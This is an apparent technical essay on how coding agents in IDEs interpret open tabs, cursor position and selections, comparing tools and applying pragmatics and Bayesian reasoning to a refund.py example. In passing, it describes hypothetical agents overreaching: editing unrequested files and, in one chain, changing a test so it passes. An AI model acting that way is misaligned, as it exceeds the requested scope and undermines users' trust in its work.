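# Open editor tabs and cursor position as evidence of what a user wants from a coding agent

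## What an editor reveals and how an agent can misread it

Developers read, edit and run code in an integrated development environment (IDE), such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code) or Cursor. Many now work there with a coding agent, a language model that can search, read and edit files and run commands to carry out a request. An agent connected to an IDE usually receives information about the editor along with the user's message. This may include the name of the file in front of the user, the names of other open files, and any highlighted text. It often makes clear what the user means, but it can also mislead the agent, because people also open files for reasons unrelated to the request.

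In a hypothetical case, a user has spent several messages discussing a bug in refund.py with an agent. The user opens staging_config.py, the settings file for a test server, to check something unrelated, then types "now add logging" into the chat. The user wants log messages in the refund code, but the agent edits staging_config.py, the open file. The edit could seem reasonable, because a settings file is a sensible place for logging options and the user didn't name a file.

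### From the screen to the prompt

A language model only produces text, and software called the harness turns that text into action. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) explains that the harness assembles the context, gives the model a set of tools, runs the model's tool calls and feeds the results back. The harness sends the model text called the prompt, and the user's message is only one part of it. VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* lists the other parts: system instructions, the user's customizations, the conversation so far, editor information such as the active file or selection, anything the user explicitly referenced, and tool output. In the refund.py case, the conversation points to one file, the editor information points to another, and the message names neither.

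Editor state is what the IDE can report at a given moment: the active file, the open tabs, recently viewed files, the cursor position and the selection. Products differ in how much of it they send to the agent. Each item results from something the user did, but that action is often less significant than the item suggests.

The active file is the one in the tab that has, or last had, the user's focus. VS Code's extension API defines the active editor as the one that has focus or, when none has, the one that "has changed input most recently". Clicking into the chat box takes focus away from the code, but the last file generally stays active while the user types. This is how staging_config.py can still be the active file when the user writes a message about refunds.

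According to VS Code's *User interface*, a single click on a file in the file list opens it in a preview tab, which the next single click reuses for another file. Double-clicking the file or starting to edit it gives it a tab of its own. VS Code also restores open files when the user restarts it, so a tab may be left over from last week's work. The program can also treat a document as open when no editor on the screen shows it, which can mislead extension authors.

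The editor adds a file to the recently viewed list when the user opens it or switches to it, and the file can stay there after another replaces it in the preview tab. The cursor moves when the user clicks, presses the arrow keys, or jumps to a search result or an error. The selection is text the user highlighted by dragging the mouse or holding Shift. The user may want to ask about that text, or may have copied it ten minutes ago and never clicked away.

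These items all describe a single moment, whereas *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) uses a history of IDE operations. An operation is a user action such as editing code, switching views, selecting code or running a terminal command. The study records each operation's type, content and time, and the file, function or region it affected. A series of consecutive operations is called a trace. In one sample trace, a developer writes a retry decorator (a wrapper that repeats a failed call) in utils.py, adds an import in alpha_vantage_common.py, switches back to utils.py to look at the decorator, and then returns to alpha_vantage_common.py. A snapshot taken while the developer was looking at the decorator would show utils.py as the active file, even though the developer had gone there only to consult it.

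### Ambient and explicit context

Ambient context is information the harness attaches without the user choosing it for this request. Explicit context is files or text that the user names, attaches, or mentions with a symbol such as @. VS Code's term for ambient context is "implicit". In the Cursor forum thread *Agent receives unrelated “focused file / recently viewed” context without chat isolation*, a staff reply uses the terms "ambient" and "explicit" and ranks explicit context above the list of open and recent files.

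Context from an editor is explicit when the user chooses to include it in a message and ambient when the editor sends it automatically. The same lines of code can be either. In the VS Code extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, text that the user highlights goes to the model automatically, so it is ambient. If the user also presses a keyboard shortcut, the extension inserts a reference to those lines into the message, with the file name and line numbers, which makes them explicit. A highlight is more specific than an open tab because the user chose which lines to select, but the agent can't tell from the highlight alone whether the user selected them for this message.

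Vendors send ambient context because people leave much unsaid. An agent can't interpret "fix this" or "why does it fail here" from the words alone, because "this" and "here" refer to something outside the sentence, which a colleague at the same desk would find by looking at the screen. Command Code, a smaller coding tool, advertises that its IDE connection lets users type "fix this" without pasting in paths or line numbers. OpenAI's *Codex IDE extension features* promises shorter prompts and faster, more relevant results when its agent has the open files and selected code.

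In *Agents suddenly can't see currently open tabs*, a user of Cursor 1.4.3 reported that agents asked about the open tab had begun to search the whole codebase for what the user meant. This is one person's account of one release, but it fits the reason Cursor's staff gave for sending agents the list of open tabs. They said that without it, the agent often loses track of what the user is looking at and starts to change unrelated code. On this view, removing editor state would also cause wrong edits.

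"Now add logging" is harder to interpret than "fix this" because it has no pointing word to direct the agent to the screen. It doesn't say where the logging should go, so the agent could infer the place from the earlier work or from the open file. The word "now" suggests a next step in the work already under way, which favors refund.py, but a user who has just switched to another file might use it too. If the user had typed the same words in a terminal, the other file might never have been a candidate. OpenAI's *Workflows* notes that its IDE extension includes open files automatically, while users of its command-line tool usually have to name paths. Some command-line agents do connect to an IDE, and the same ambiguity then arises.

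*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes how Cline, an agent that runs as a VS Code extension, can also use the type errors, style warnings and build failures in the editor's "Problems" panel. Unlike these diagnostics, the active file is a fact about the user rather than the code, and an agent can connect it to the request only by guessing why the user opened it.

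GitHub's *Multi-file editing, code review, custom instructions and more* (2024) announced a control for leaving the editor context out of a chat message. It said that language models are generally good at judging whether context is relevant, but that the editor context might still affect how a model interprets a question about something else.

### Three errors and a harness fault

An agent can misread the target, which is the file or code region the user wants it to work on, or the scope, which is what and how much the user wants done. For "now add logging", the target is the refund code in refund.py, and the scope is a few log statements there, with no new settings and no changes to other modules.

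An agent over-weights editor state when it treats that state as stronger evidence of intent than it is. This can happen even when the agent edits nothing. Suppose the user asks "what did we decide about the rounding?" while staging_config.py is still the focused file, and the agent describes the numeric settings in that file. The user loses a minute, perhaps more if the answer sounds plausible enough to act on. The Cursor thread about the focused file began with this kind of incident, in which an agent answered about the wrong one of two investigations.

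A wrong-target edit is a change to a file or region other than the one the user meant, as when the agent puts logging into staging_config.py. Giving too much weight to the active file is one of several causes. An agent may also know what the user wants but look for it in the wrong place. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as IDE agents, has a failure category called "wrong file targeting", and its example is an agent that adjusts a helper or interface file when the bug is in a backend service. In that case the user has asked for a repair, perhaps without having a file in mind, and the agent has misdiagnosed the program. Better information about the user's screen might not prevent such failures, and counting them as evidence about open tabs would exaggerate the problem of over-weighting the active file.

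An agent can also find the right target but misjudge the scope. Suppose the user clicks through invoice.py and payout.py to see how colleagues format their log messages, then types "now add logging". The agent correctly adds logging to refund.py but also adds it to the other two files, because the harness listed them as recently viewed. The user now has to find and undo two unwanted changes. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving agents in an instrumented IDE, describes the general pattern of an agent changing content outside the scope of the request and the user having to revert it.

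*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between "misread developer intent", where the agent acts on a wrong interpretation of the request, and "self-initiated overreach", where it goes beyond the stated scope. Misread intent covers much more than choosing the wrong file. In one example, the agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. The browsing example above could fit either label, because the user never stated a scope for the agent to exceed. Neither label indicates whether an open tab contributed to the mistake.

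In the three errors, the model draws the wrong conclusion about the user. A harness fault can do the same damage to files even when the model's conclusion is right. VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses* says that the model chooses the actions and the harness coordinates the system that carries them out. A harness fault occurs, for example, when the model correctly proposes a change to refund.py but the harness applies it to staging_config.py because that tab is in front.

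Cursor users have reported faults of this sort. In *Cursor Applies Changes to Incorrect File When Not Opened*, the model proposed changes to fetchSurveys.ts, but the apply button switched to whichever file was open. In the user's example, that was input_surveys.json, and clicking the button put the changes there. In *Apply in" suggests wrong file*, another user found that the button offered only the active file, never the one the model had said needed changing. A reply called this a quirk of the interface and suggested a different setting. Both reports concern a design in which the user clicked a button to apply each suggestion.

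A user who finds code in the wrong file cannot tell from the file alone whether the model chose that file or a button put the code in the wrong tab. The transcript can show which happened if it records the file the model named. The difference matters because training a model to read its users better would not fix the button.

### From completion to agents

Before agents were common, editors gave language models the cursor position and nearby code for autocomplete, a task in which both were much safer to use. Traditional autocomplete mostly matches what the user types against names already in the codebase, while AI autocomplete proposes new code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) gives the example of a developer who types the first line of a function called add_two_numbers(a, b) and receives the suggestion "return a + b". According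 to GitLab's *Code Suggestions contextual awareness*, one such system uses the name, extension and content of the current file, including the text before and after the cursor, and by default the files open in other tabs.

In this kind of completion, the user has put the cursor where they want to type, so the system has to infer what to write but not where. The suggestion is usually a line or a short block. An unrelated open tab may make it worse, for instance by introducing a variable name from the wrong module, but the user can ignore the suggestion and keep typing.

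For an agent, the cursor is only a clue to what the user wants done. The work may belong in the function under the cursor, in another file, or in a file that does not exist yet. People typing code have to look at the place where it goes, but once they hand a task to an agent, they can look at something else. In *Please stop automatically adding “Tab*, one Cursor user complained that when they read unrelated work, the agent read it too and became confused. As agents do more work unattended, what is on the user's screen will probably have less to do with the task.

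A wrong guess can also affect more of the code, because one message starts what Kasper calls a turn, which may run through many rounds. In each round the harness builds a new prompt from the current workspace, calls the model, executes its tool calls and records the results, so later rounds build on earlier edits. In the refund.py case, the agent might add a logging block to staging_config.py, search for the modules that load those settings, add imports to each of them, run the tests, find that one test compares the settings with a fixed list, and change the test. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the user returns to five changed files and a refund function that still logs nothing.

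The loop also gives the agent chances to recover. It can read refund.py before it writes anything, or ask which file the user meant. The harness can also stop the agent before it makes a mistaken edit. In manual mode, the Claude Code extension shows the user a side-by-side comparison and asks permission before an edit, so the first proposed change to staging_config.py would expose the mistake. In the "Auto" and "Edit automatically" modes, the agent edits most files in the workspace without asking, and the user may discover the misreading only after the run ends.

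## What coding tools send to the model

Coding tools differ in which editor state they attach to a message, and few of their makers publish the whole prompt. Some harnesses are open source, so anyone can check them. For others, the evidence comes from documentation or staff posts on support forums. *Inside the Scaffold* left out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source, and Cursor because outsiders can't inspect its AI backend. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Code, using a circulating snapshot of its source, along with ten other harnesses.

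### One message, step by step

Google has documented in detail how its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, gets information from the editor. *Gemini CLI + VS Code* (Keshive, Wotherspoon and Betts, 2025) announced in August that the agent could now access open files and selected text in VS Code. Google's *What's new in Gemini Code Assist* gives 0.1.20 as the earliest version with this feature. A companion editor extension sends the information to the agent, and Google's *Gemini CLI companion plugin* (2025) specifies what it should send, so that other developers can write companions for other editors.

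Suppose the user in the refund.py example runs Gemini CLI in VS Code's terminal and clicks on staging_config.py. The companion should notify the agent because the focused file has changed. It should do the same when the user opens or closes a file, moves the cursor or changes the selection. Google recommends a 50-millisecond "debounce", in which the companion waits for a brief pause in activity and sends one update instead of dozens.

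The update lists the open files, with each file's full path and the time the user last focused it. For the active file, the companion adds the cursor position and any selected text. In this case, the user focused staging_config.py most recently and refund.py a few minutes earlier.

Gemini CLI then sorts the list by time of last focus. It treats the most recently focused file as the active one and discards any cursor position or selection reported for the rest. It keeps at most ten files and 16 kilobytes of selected text, and sends the result to the model. The format has no field for how long a file was in view, whether the user edited it, or how it came to be open. If a user spends an hour in refund.py and then five seconds in staging_config.py, Gemini CLI therefore lists staging_config.py first.

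Google's specification doesn't cover where this information goes in the prompt, but a description of OpenAI's Codex does. Codex is a coding agent available as an IDE extension and a command-line tool. In May 2026 the command-line tool gained an /ide command, which fetches editor state from the extension. Navigara's *Eric Traut* (2026), a profile of an OpenAI engineer's contributions, reproduces Traut's description of the change. The harness inserts the open files and the selection into the user's prompt and marks what the user typed with the heading "My request for Codex". Traut wrote that the desktop app and the IDE extension use the same convention.

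If the user types "now add logging", the model receives one user message containing the open files, including staging_config.py, followed by the heading and the user's three words. The system instructions are a separate part of the prompt. Because the harness's text and the user's text share one message, the heading has to mark which words are the request.

Codex removes the inserted text when it displays the conversation. A user who scrolls back after a wrong edit sees "now add logging" but nothing about staging_config.py, even though the model received both. Traut's instructions for testing the feature suggest that users can check whether the model is receiving this text by asking the agent which files are open. The agent should not be able to answer until the user turns on /ide.

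Accounts differ on when the harness gets the editor state. Traut described a harness that requests it on demand, while *Codex CLI /ide Context Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an editor that sends an update whenever the focus changes. Traut's account is safer to rely on because it accompanied the code, but in both accounts the model gets recent state with each prompt.

Claude Code also sends fresh context with each prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, a message written while the agent is busy waits in a queue and keeps the selection the user had when they pressed Enter. Without this rule, a user could highlight a function, ask the agent to simplify it, highlight something else while waiting, and have the request apply to the wrong lines.

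### Cursor's move from contents to paths

Cursor has changed its design at least twice. It used to attach the whole current file to a chat. In mid-2025, version 1.3 replaced the file with an item called "Active Tab", which referred to whichever file was in front. In *Is there a way to disable adding `Active Tab` to every chat?*, a 2025 forum thread, staff explained that attaching whole files had used too much context, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. They said that in many agent runs the new design used significantly fewer tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, but they gave no figure.

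At roughly ten tokens a line, attaching a 1,500-line file takes 15,000 tokens, while sending only its path takes perhaps 15. The harness builds a new prompt for each round of a turn, so an attached file could use those 15,000 tokens many times. The attached copy also goes out of date when someone edits the file, whereas an agent that follows the path reads the current version.

A path is enough because agents can open files themselves. Cursor's staff gave this reason for dropping the attachment. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied, which did not include Cursor, retrieved code with embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). The harnesses relied on text search, file-name patterns and syntax parsers instead.

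However, the model has to guess more when it gets only the path. With all of staging_config.py in the prompt, the model could see that the file had nothing to do with refunds. With only the path, it has to either open the file with a tool call or judge it by its name. It also has to guess whether the user wants the file changed, wants it used as a reference, or just left it open. When a user asked about this, a staff member said the agent decides whether to read the file based on the user's instructions. That works for "fix the typo in this file", but "now add logging" doesn't indicate whether the open file is relevant.

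In the 2025 design, the user could see the reference in the chat box and remove it before sending. Staff wrote in the thread that some users complained when Cursor didn't add the file automatically. Another user later complained of having to remove the reference for every new message, and staff suggested posting a feature request.

By April 2026, Cursor was sending a list of open and recently viewed files. A_K2 reported this for version 3.0.16 in *Recently Viewed Files Injected into Chats* and asked how to turn it off. Staff answered that there was no setting to do so, and that the list contained only paths and line counts. Cursor attaches the list to the first user message of a chat. The user's rules, which are standing instructions for the agent, come earlier, in the system prompt. A rule can therefore ask the model to ignore the list, but it can't keep the list out of the prompt.

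A_K2 also asked an agent what it had received. The agent reported two recently viewed files, the latest first, no open files, and a warning that these files "may or may not be relevant to the current conversation". A model's account of its own prompt could be inaccurate, and Cursor's staff neither confirmed nor corrected the wording in the thread. If the quotation is right, the warning is against assuming that a file matters, but it doesn't help the model work out which ones do.

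The list goes further back in time than the active tab does. A file can stay on it after the user closes the file, and starting a new chat doesn't clear it. A user who requested an off switch found five files from unrelated work in one chat's list. One was .git/COMMIT_EDITMSG, which the version-control program Git creates to hold the description of a change. Git opens that file for the user, so its presence on the list is almost no evidence of what the user wants to do next. The same user wrote that the chat window doesn't display the list.

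Cursor's agents also receive a snapshot of Git's list of changed files at the start of a chat, according to an agent that a user in the thread questioned. That agent had relied on the snapshot because its live commands had returned nothing. Information that the harness attaches only once can become outdated as the user works. Cursor's staff didn't say in the thread whether later messages include an updated list of viewed files.

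### How the other tools compare

Claude Code's extension sends the path of the active file and the text of any selection. The prompt box shows the file's name and the number of selected lines. According to Anthropic, users can turn off sharing of the open file in version 2.1.271 and later, and of the selection in version 2.1.300 and later. Even when sharing of the open file is off, its path still goes to the model if the message includes text selected in it.

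If the user selects text in a file that Git ignores or that VS Code's search settings exclude, the extension's chat panel by default sends at most the file's path. This filter doesn't apply when Claude Code runs in the terminal. But if a rule denies the agent permission to read a file, the model receives neither the selected text nor the notice that the file is open. Unlike the selection, errors and warnings in the Problems panel reach the model only when it requests them through a tool.

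According to JetBrains' *Codex*, dated October 2026, when OpenAI's Codex agent runs inside JetBrains AI Assistant 2026.3, each request includes the name of the active file and any selected text. An indicator in the chat box shows whether this sharing is on, and clicking the indicator turns sharing off. In OpenAI's own extension, the agent also receives the other open files.

JetBrains documents less about the assistant's own chat. In *AI Assistant sees outdated files and attaches random files*, Dietrich reported in 2026 that the chat had brought in unrelated files. Someone apparently from JetBrains support replied, suggesting turning off a setting called Codebase Mode, but added that the assistant might still include the open file or the selection.

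OpenAI encourages users of its extension to choose their tabs with the agent in mind. One recipe in its workflow guide begins with opening the file where the user thinks the bug is, along with the nearest code that calls it. GitHub's *Understanding Copilot Context* similarly advises users of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, to keep tests, utilities and type definitions open beside the component they are working on. A user who follows this advice opens tabs to tell the agent something, but none of the formats described above distinguishes those tabs from ones left open from earlier work.

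GitHub's Copilot guide lists open files, the cursor position, imported files and the conversation among the sources of context. When these don't all fit, the code nearest the cursor comes first, followed by files the user has explicitly referenced, recently modified files, and files that the current file imports. This order doesn't show which of the included files the user wants changed. The guide covers autocomplete and chat together, so it doesn't establish what Copilot's agent receives. VS Code's documentation mentions the active file or selection.

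Little is certain about the two remaining tools, Antigravity and Cline. Google's *IDE Integration* lists Antigravity, Google's agent-based IDE, among the editors that can run the Gemini CLI companion, so a user who runs Gemini CLI there gets the context described earlier. This doesn't show what Antigravity's built-in agent receives. On Mintlify, a documentation site, a summary of Cline's prompt mentions "environment details" that the harness adds at the end of a message, but it doesn't list them and isn't Cline's own documentation.

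The table marks a cell "unknown" where no statement from the vendor or its staff settles the matter.

| Tool and version or date | Editor state, and when the tool sends it | Paths or contents | Number of files | Can the user see it? | Can the user turn it off? | Caveat to the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 3.0.16, April 2026 | Open and recently viewed files, with a chat's first message | Paths and line counts | Unknown | Not in the chat window, according to a user | No | "May or may not be relevant", as an agent quoted it | A_K2 |
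| Claude Code in VS Code, November 2026 | Active file and selection, with each message | Path of the file, text of the selection | One | Yes, in the prompt box | Yes, with separate settings for file and selection | Unknown | Anthropic |
| GitHub Copilot, undated guide | Open files and cursor position; timing unknown | Contents of open files; the agent's format is unknown | Unknown | In part: chat shows the files a response refers to | In chat, through a control announced in 2024 | Unknown | GitHub |
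| OpenAI Codex IDE extension, 2026 | Open files and selection, automatically | Text of the selection; unknown for open files | Unknown | The transcript hides it | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI, Navigara |
| OpenAI Codex command-line tool with /ide, May 2026 | Open files and selection, with each prompt | Text of the selection; unknown for open files | Unknown | A label shows that it is on, but the transcript hides it | Yes, with /ide | Unknown | Navigara, Vaughan |
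| Gemini CLI with IDE companion, September 2025 | Recent files, cursor and selection; the editor reports each change | Paths, and up to 16 KB of selected text | Up to 10 | The command /ide status lists the files | Yes, with /ide disable | Unknown | Google, Google |
| Google Antigravity's own agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Cline | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None from the vendor |
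| JetBrains AI Assistant 2026.3 with Codex, October 2026 | Active file and selection, with each request | Name of the file, text of the selection | One | An indicator shows whether it is on | Yes, by clicking the indicator | Unknown | JetBrains |
| JetBrains AI Assistant's own chat, 2026 | Possibly the open file or the selection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Dietrich |

The same editor state can therefore produce different prompts. If staging_config.py is in the active tab and refund.py is in another, Claude Code's automatic context names only staging_config.py, while Gemini CLI's names both files, with staging_config.py first. Naming one file gives the model fewer distractions, but here it is the wrong file, and only the conversation points to refund.py. A list includes the right file, along with whatever else the user has looked at.

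The caveats column has the fewest entries. A harness could label the same path "the user's current file" or "a file that happens to be open", and the model might treat it differently depending on the label. Without seeing the exact wording, outsiders can't tell whether a wrong edit came from the model's judgment or from a misleading label.

### How completion tools choose among open files

Autocomplete systems used open files before agents did, as a source of similar code. In 2023, GitHub described a technique in Copilot called "neighboring tabs". Copilot's first version had considered only the file the user was typing in. With neighboring tabs, it searched every open file for code similar to that around the cursor and added the matches to the prompt. Copilot had to select code this way because the models fast enough for it could process only about 6,000 characters at a time.

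GitHub's engineers ran A/B tests to decide how close a match had to be to be included, and a very low threshold worked best. Albert Ziegler, an engineer on the project, explained that including the best available match was better than including nothing, even when that match was not very good. Neighboring tabs raised the rate at which users accepted suggestions by a relative 5%, which would be an increase from 30% to 31.5%, for example.

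GitHub's later guide to Copilot's context gives the example of a developer writing a function that looks up a user in a database. With no other file open, Copilot might suggest a generic database query. If database.ts is open in another tab, it can suggest the project's own function, queryOne. With autocomplete, the developer has already chosen where the code goes, so the 5% gain doesn't show that open files help an agent choose where to put code.

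JetBrains has published a more exact account of this kind of ranking in *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of completion models for JetBrains IDEs that can take in about 8,000 tokens. In one of the paper's methods, the software collects candidate files, starting with those closest to the current file in the project's folders. It cuts each file into overlapping chunks of a few lines and scores every chunk against a window of the same size around the cursor. It then puts the highest-scoring chunks into the prompt, whichever files they come from.

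The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. If A is the set of tokens in the window and B the set of tokens in a chunk, then

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two pieces of code is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0, when they share no tokens, to 1, when they contain the same tokens. Pavlichenko and colleagues chose it because it selected relevant code well and required much less computation than comparing embeddings.

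As a simplified example with whole words as tokens, suppose the window around the cursor in refund.py contains the words def, refund, order, amount, round and total. A chunk of invoice.py contains def, invoice, order, amount, round and total. The two share five of their seven distinct words, so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. A chunk of audit_log.py contains import, logging, logger, info, order and message. It shares only "order" with the window, out of eleven distinct words, so its score is 1/11, or about 0.09.

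The code from invoice.py is probably the better example if the user is about to write another calculation, but audit_log.py would help more if they are about to add a log message, because it shows how the project writes logs. The scores are the same in both cases because they depend on the code already around the cursor, not on what the user plans to write next.

When Mellum is in use, the software also adds files the developer has recently interacted with to the list of candidates. Pavlichenko and colleagues reason that such files are often connected, for instance when one defines a function and another calls it. They couldn't include recent files in training, because their training data came from stored code, which has no record of what anyone was viewing.

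This limits what their test results can show about recent files. Fine-tuning with project context and more realistic gaps to fill raised the multilingual model's score from 0.48 to 0.63 on JetBrains' own benchmark, which measures how much of a suggestion matches the real code before the first mismatch. The benchmark also consists of stored code, so viewing history can't explain the improvement.

Mellum still ranks chunks from recent files by similarity. If the user glances at staging_config.py and returns to refund.py, staging_config.py becomes a candidate, but its chunks probably share few tokens with the refund code and would rank below chunks from other files. Gemini CLI ranks its list of files by when the user last focused them, regardless of similarity, so the same glance puts staging_config.py near the top.

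## How much an open file says about what the user wants

### Signs and messages

A user who glances at staging_config.py for five seconds can put it at the top of the list of open files that a model receives. How much the model should conclude from that depends partly on whether the user meant to tell it anything by opening the file. The philosopher H. P. Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning, since they are a symptom and nobody is using them to say anything. Three rings on a bus's bell have nonnatural meaning when the conductor uses them to tell someone that the bus is full.

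Natural meaning can't be false, so if a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But a conductor can mistakenly ring three times, the signal for a full bus, when the bus is half empty.

By this test, an open tab naturally means little more than that a person or a program opened the file. It doesn't naturally mean that the user wants the file changed, because people often have files open that they want left alone. In one of Grice's examples, someone puts on a tail coat. Onlookers may correctly conclude that the person is going to a dance, but the person hasn't told them so.

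According to Grice, a speaker who means something intends to affect an audience partly by having the audience recognize that intention. A user who highlights a function and types "fix this" meets this condition, because the request works only if the agent recognizes that both the words and the highlight are meant for it.

A highlight with no such words is harder to classify, because a leftover highlight can look the same as one the user made for the agent. Grice discusses frowning, which a person may do without thinking or on purpose to convey displeasure, and those two frowns can also look the same.

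Some users open tabs for the agent's benefit, as vendors' guides advise. This resembles another of Grice's cases, in which a man leaves the china his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to see. He wants her to know and doesn't hide that, but Grice doesn't count this as telling her. Similarly, a developer who keeps the tests open beside a component is leaving them for the agent to find. The harness will pick up the files whether or not the model infers why they are open.

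Grice wrote that when a speaker's words leave doubt about their meaning, we ask which reading would fit a purpose the speaker obviously has. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. The user in the refund.py case obviously wants to sort out the refund code, and "now add logging" fits that purpose.

### What the user knows the agent can see

People choose their words according to what they think the listener knows. In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), the psychologists Clark and Marshall use stories about two people, Ann and Bob, to show how this can go wrong. In one story, they read in the newspaper that a cinema is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. A later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann then finds the paper with his circle, but Bob can't know that she has seen it. Later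 she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing that night.

Ann and Bob both know the movie is *Monkey Business*. Bob will still probably think Ann is asking about *A Day at the Races*, because as far as he knows she never saw the correction. They lack what Clark and Marshall call mutual knowledge, which would require each of them to know which movie is showing, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

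A user may have staging_config.py open in the active tab without knowing that the harness sends its path to the agent. This user is writing for a reader who has only the conversation, so they won't choose words that depend on the path. The path may still be evidence of what the user is doing, but it can't explain why they chose these words.

Clark and Marshall argue that people normally take a shortcut instead of running through an endless list of conditions before speaking, and that the best grounds for it come from being openly present together with the thing they are talking about. If Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it, Ann can say "this candle" without further thought. She only has to assume that Bob is looking at the same time as she is, paying attention and rational, whereas with weaker evidence she would have to assume more.

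Editors differ in how much they show users of what the agent receives. Claude Code's prompt box shows roughly what the agent will receive from the editor, whereas Cursor's chat window reportedly doesn't display the list of recently viewed files. Users can hardly rely on a list they don't know exists. Even when an editor displays a label, users may stop noticing it if it is always there.

Clark and Marshall also connect these grounds to the words people use. Speakers typically use "this" or "that" while gesturing at something present (deixis), and "it" or "the function" for something that has come up in the conversation (anaphora). "Fix this" and "add a check here" therefore refer to something on the screen, with the highlight or the cursor serving as the gesture. But a user who pastes in an error message and types "fix this", for example, means the error, whatever text is selected.

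### Weighing the words against the screen

Probability theory offers a way to combine the conversation, the words and the editor state. For each file that the user might mean,

P(target | words, state) ∝ P(target) × P(words | target, state) × P(state | target)

The left side is the probability that this file is the target, given what the user typed and what the editor reported. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Calculating the right side for every candidate and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the actual probabilities. The formula is a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

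P(target) is the probability that the file is the target before considering the new message and the current editor state. Mid-chat, it depends mostly on the conversation so far. At the start of a new chat, there may be no file that stands out.

P(words | target, state) is how likely the user would be to type these words if they wanted that file changed and the screen looked as it does. Pointing words such as "this" affect the estimate through this term. Suppose the user has highlighted a function in refund.py. If they want that function fixed, they could naturally type "fix this". If they want something in invoice.py fixed, they would probably name it, because "this" would mislead anyone who could see the highlight. "Fix this" might be ten times as likely when the highlighted function is the target, which would make the highlight strong evidence. If the user doesn't know that the agent can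 see the highlight, this reasoning fails, and the agent should give the highlight less weight.

P(state | target) is the probability that the editor would look as it does if a given file were the target. It covers what Grice would call natural signs, so an open file can be evidence even if the user didn't mean anything by opening it.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that combines evidence in this way, described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. In one test, a human player in a puzzle wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the robot assistant has to infer which one from the player's moves and a single instruction. The assistant assumes the player is roughly rational, so moves that shorten the route to a gem are more likely if the player wants that gem. It uses a language model to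 estimate how likely the instruction would be under each possible plan.

Over 30 problems, the program gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both moves and words, 0.55 with words alone, and 0.31 with moves alone. A blind guess among four gems would score 0.25. In one problem, the player asks about "this" door, and the program picks the intended door even though another is just as close. An earlier study, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), similarly found that instructions greatly sped up the inference and actions resolved the remaining ambiguity.

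The researchers designed the problems to vary how much the moves and the words revealed, so 0.31 isn't a general measure of how informative actions are. But moves in the puzzle were probably more purposeful than clicks on tabs. A player has little reason to walk toward a gem they don't want, whereas a developer can open an irrelevant file with one click and forget about it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an assistant shouldn't treat its own actions as evidence of what the user wants, an error that coding agents could easily make. If an agent opens audit_log.py to display a change, and the harness later lists the file as open, it is listed because the agent chose to open it, not because the user did.

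The refund.py case, with invented numbers, shows how the formula works. Suppose the conversation favors refund.py over staging_config.py by 9 to 1, and the user would be equally likely to type "now add logging" with either file in mind. Suppose also that staging_config.py is in front 90% of the time when it is the target and 30% of the time when refund.py is the target.

| Possible target | Probability from the conversation | Chance that staging_config.py would be in front | Product | Probability after scaling |
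|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund.py | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 75% |
| staging_config.py | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 25% |

Dividing 90% by 30% gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which measures the strength of the evidence from the tab. This evidence lowers the odds in favor of refund.py from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1. The agent should be less sure of refund.py, but it is still the better guess.

The result depends much more on the 30% than on the 90%. If users always had the target file in front of them, the ratio would rise only from 3 to 3.3. The 30% is how often people have a file in front of them for some other reason, and recordings of developers at work can show how noisy their browsing is. The tab would outweigh this conversation only if that rate were below 10%.

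The same tab also matters more when there is less other evidence about what the user wants. If the user had started a new chat and the two files were equally likely at first, a likelihood ratio of 3 would make staging_config.py three times as likely as the other file. Telling the agent to always follow the active tab would therefore mislead it in the long conversation, while telling it to always ignore the tab would discard useful evidence in the new chat.

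### One click counted three times

When the user clicks on staging_config.py, the editor makes it the active file, places the cursor in it and adds it to the recently viewed files. A prompt may include all three facts. If the agent treats each as separate evidence with a ratio of 3, it gets a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which turns the 9-to-1 lead for refund.py into a 3-to-1 lead for staging_config.py. Counting the click only once would have kept refund.py, the right file, ahead by 3 to 1.

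The mistake is to multiply the ratios as if the three facts were independent. Once the agent knows that staging_config.py is the active file, it should expect the cursor to be there whether or not the file is the target, so the cursor's ratio is 1. The entry in the recently viewed list also has a ratio of 1, so the correct total is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. The cursor would be new evidence if it reflected a further action by the user, such as scrolling down to an empty logging section and clicking inside it.

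Engineers who combine readings from several sensors also have to avoid double counting. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for what partly dependent sources are worth. If k sources have normally distributed errors of equal spread, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

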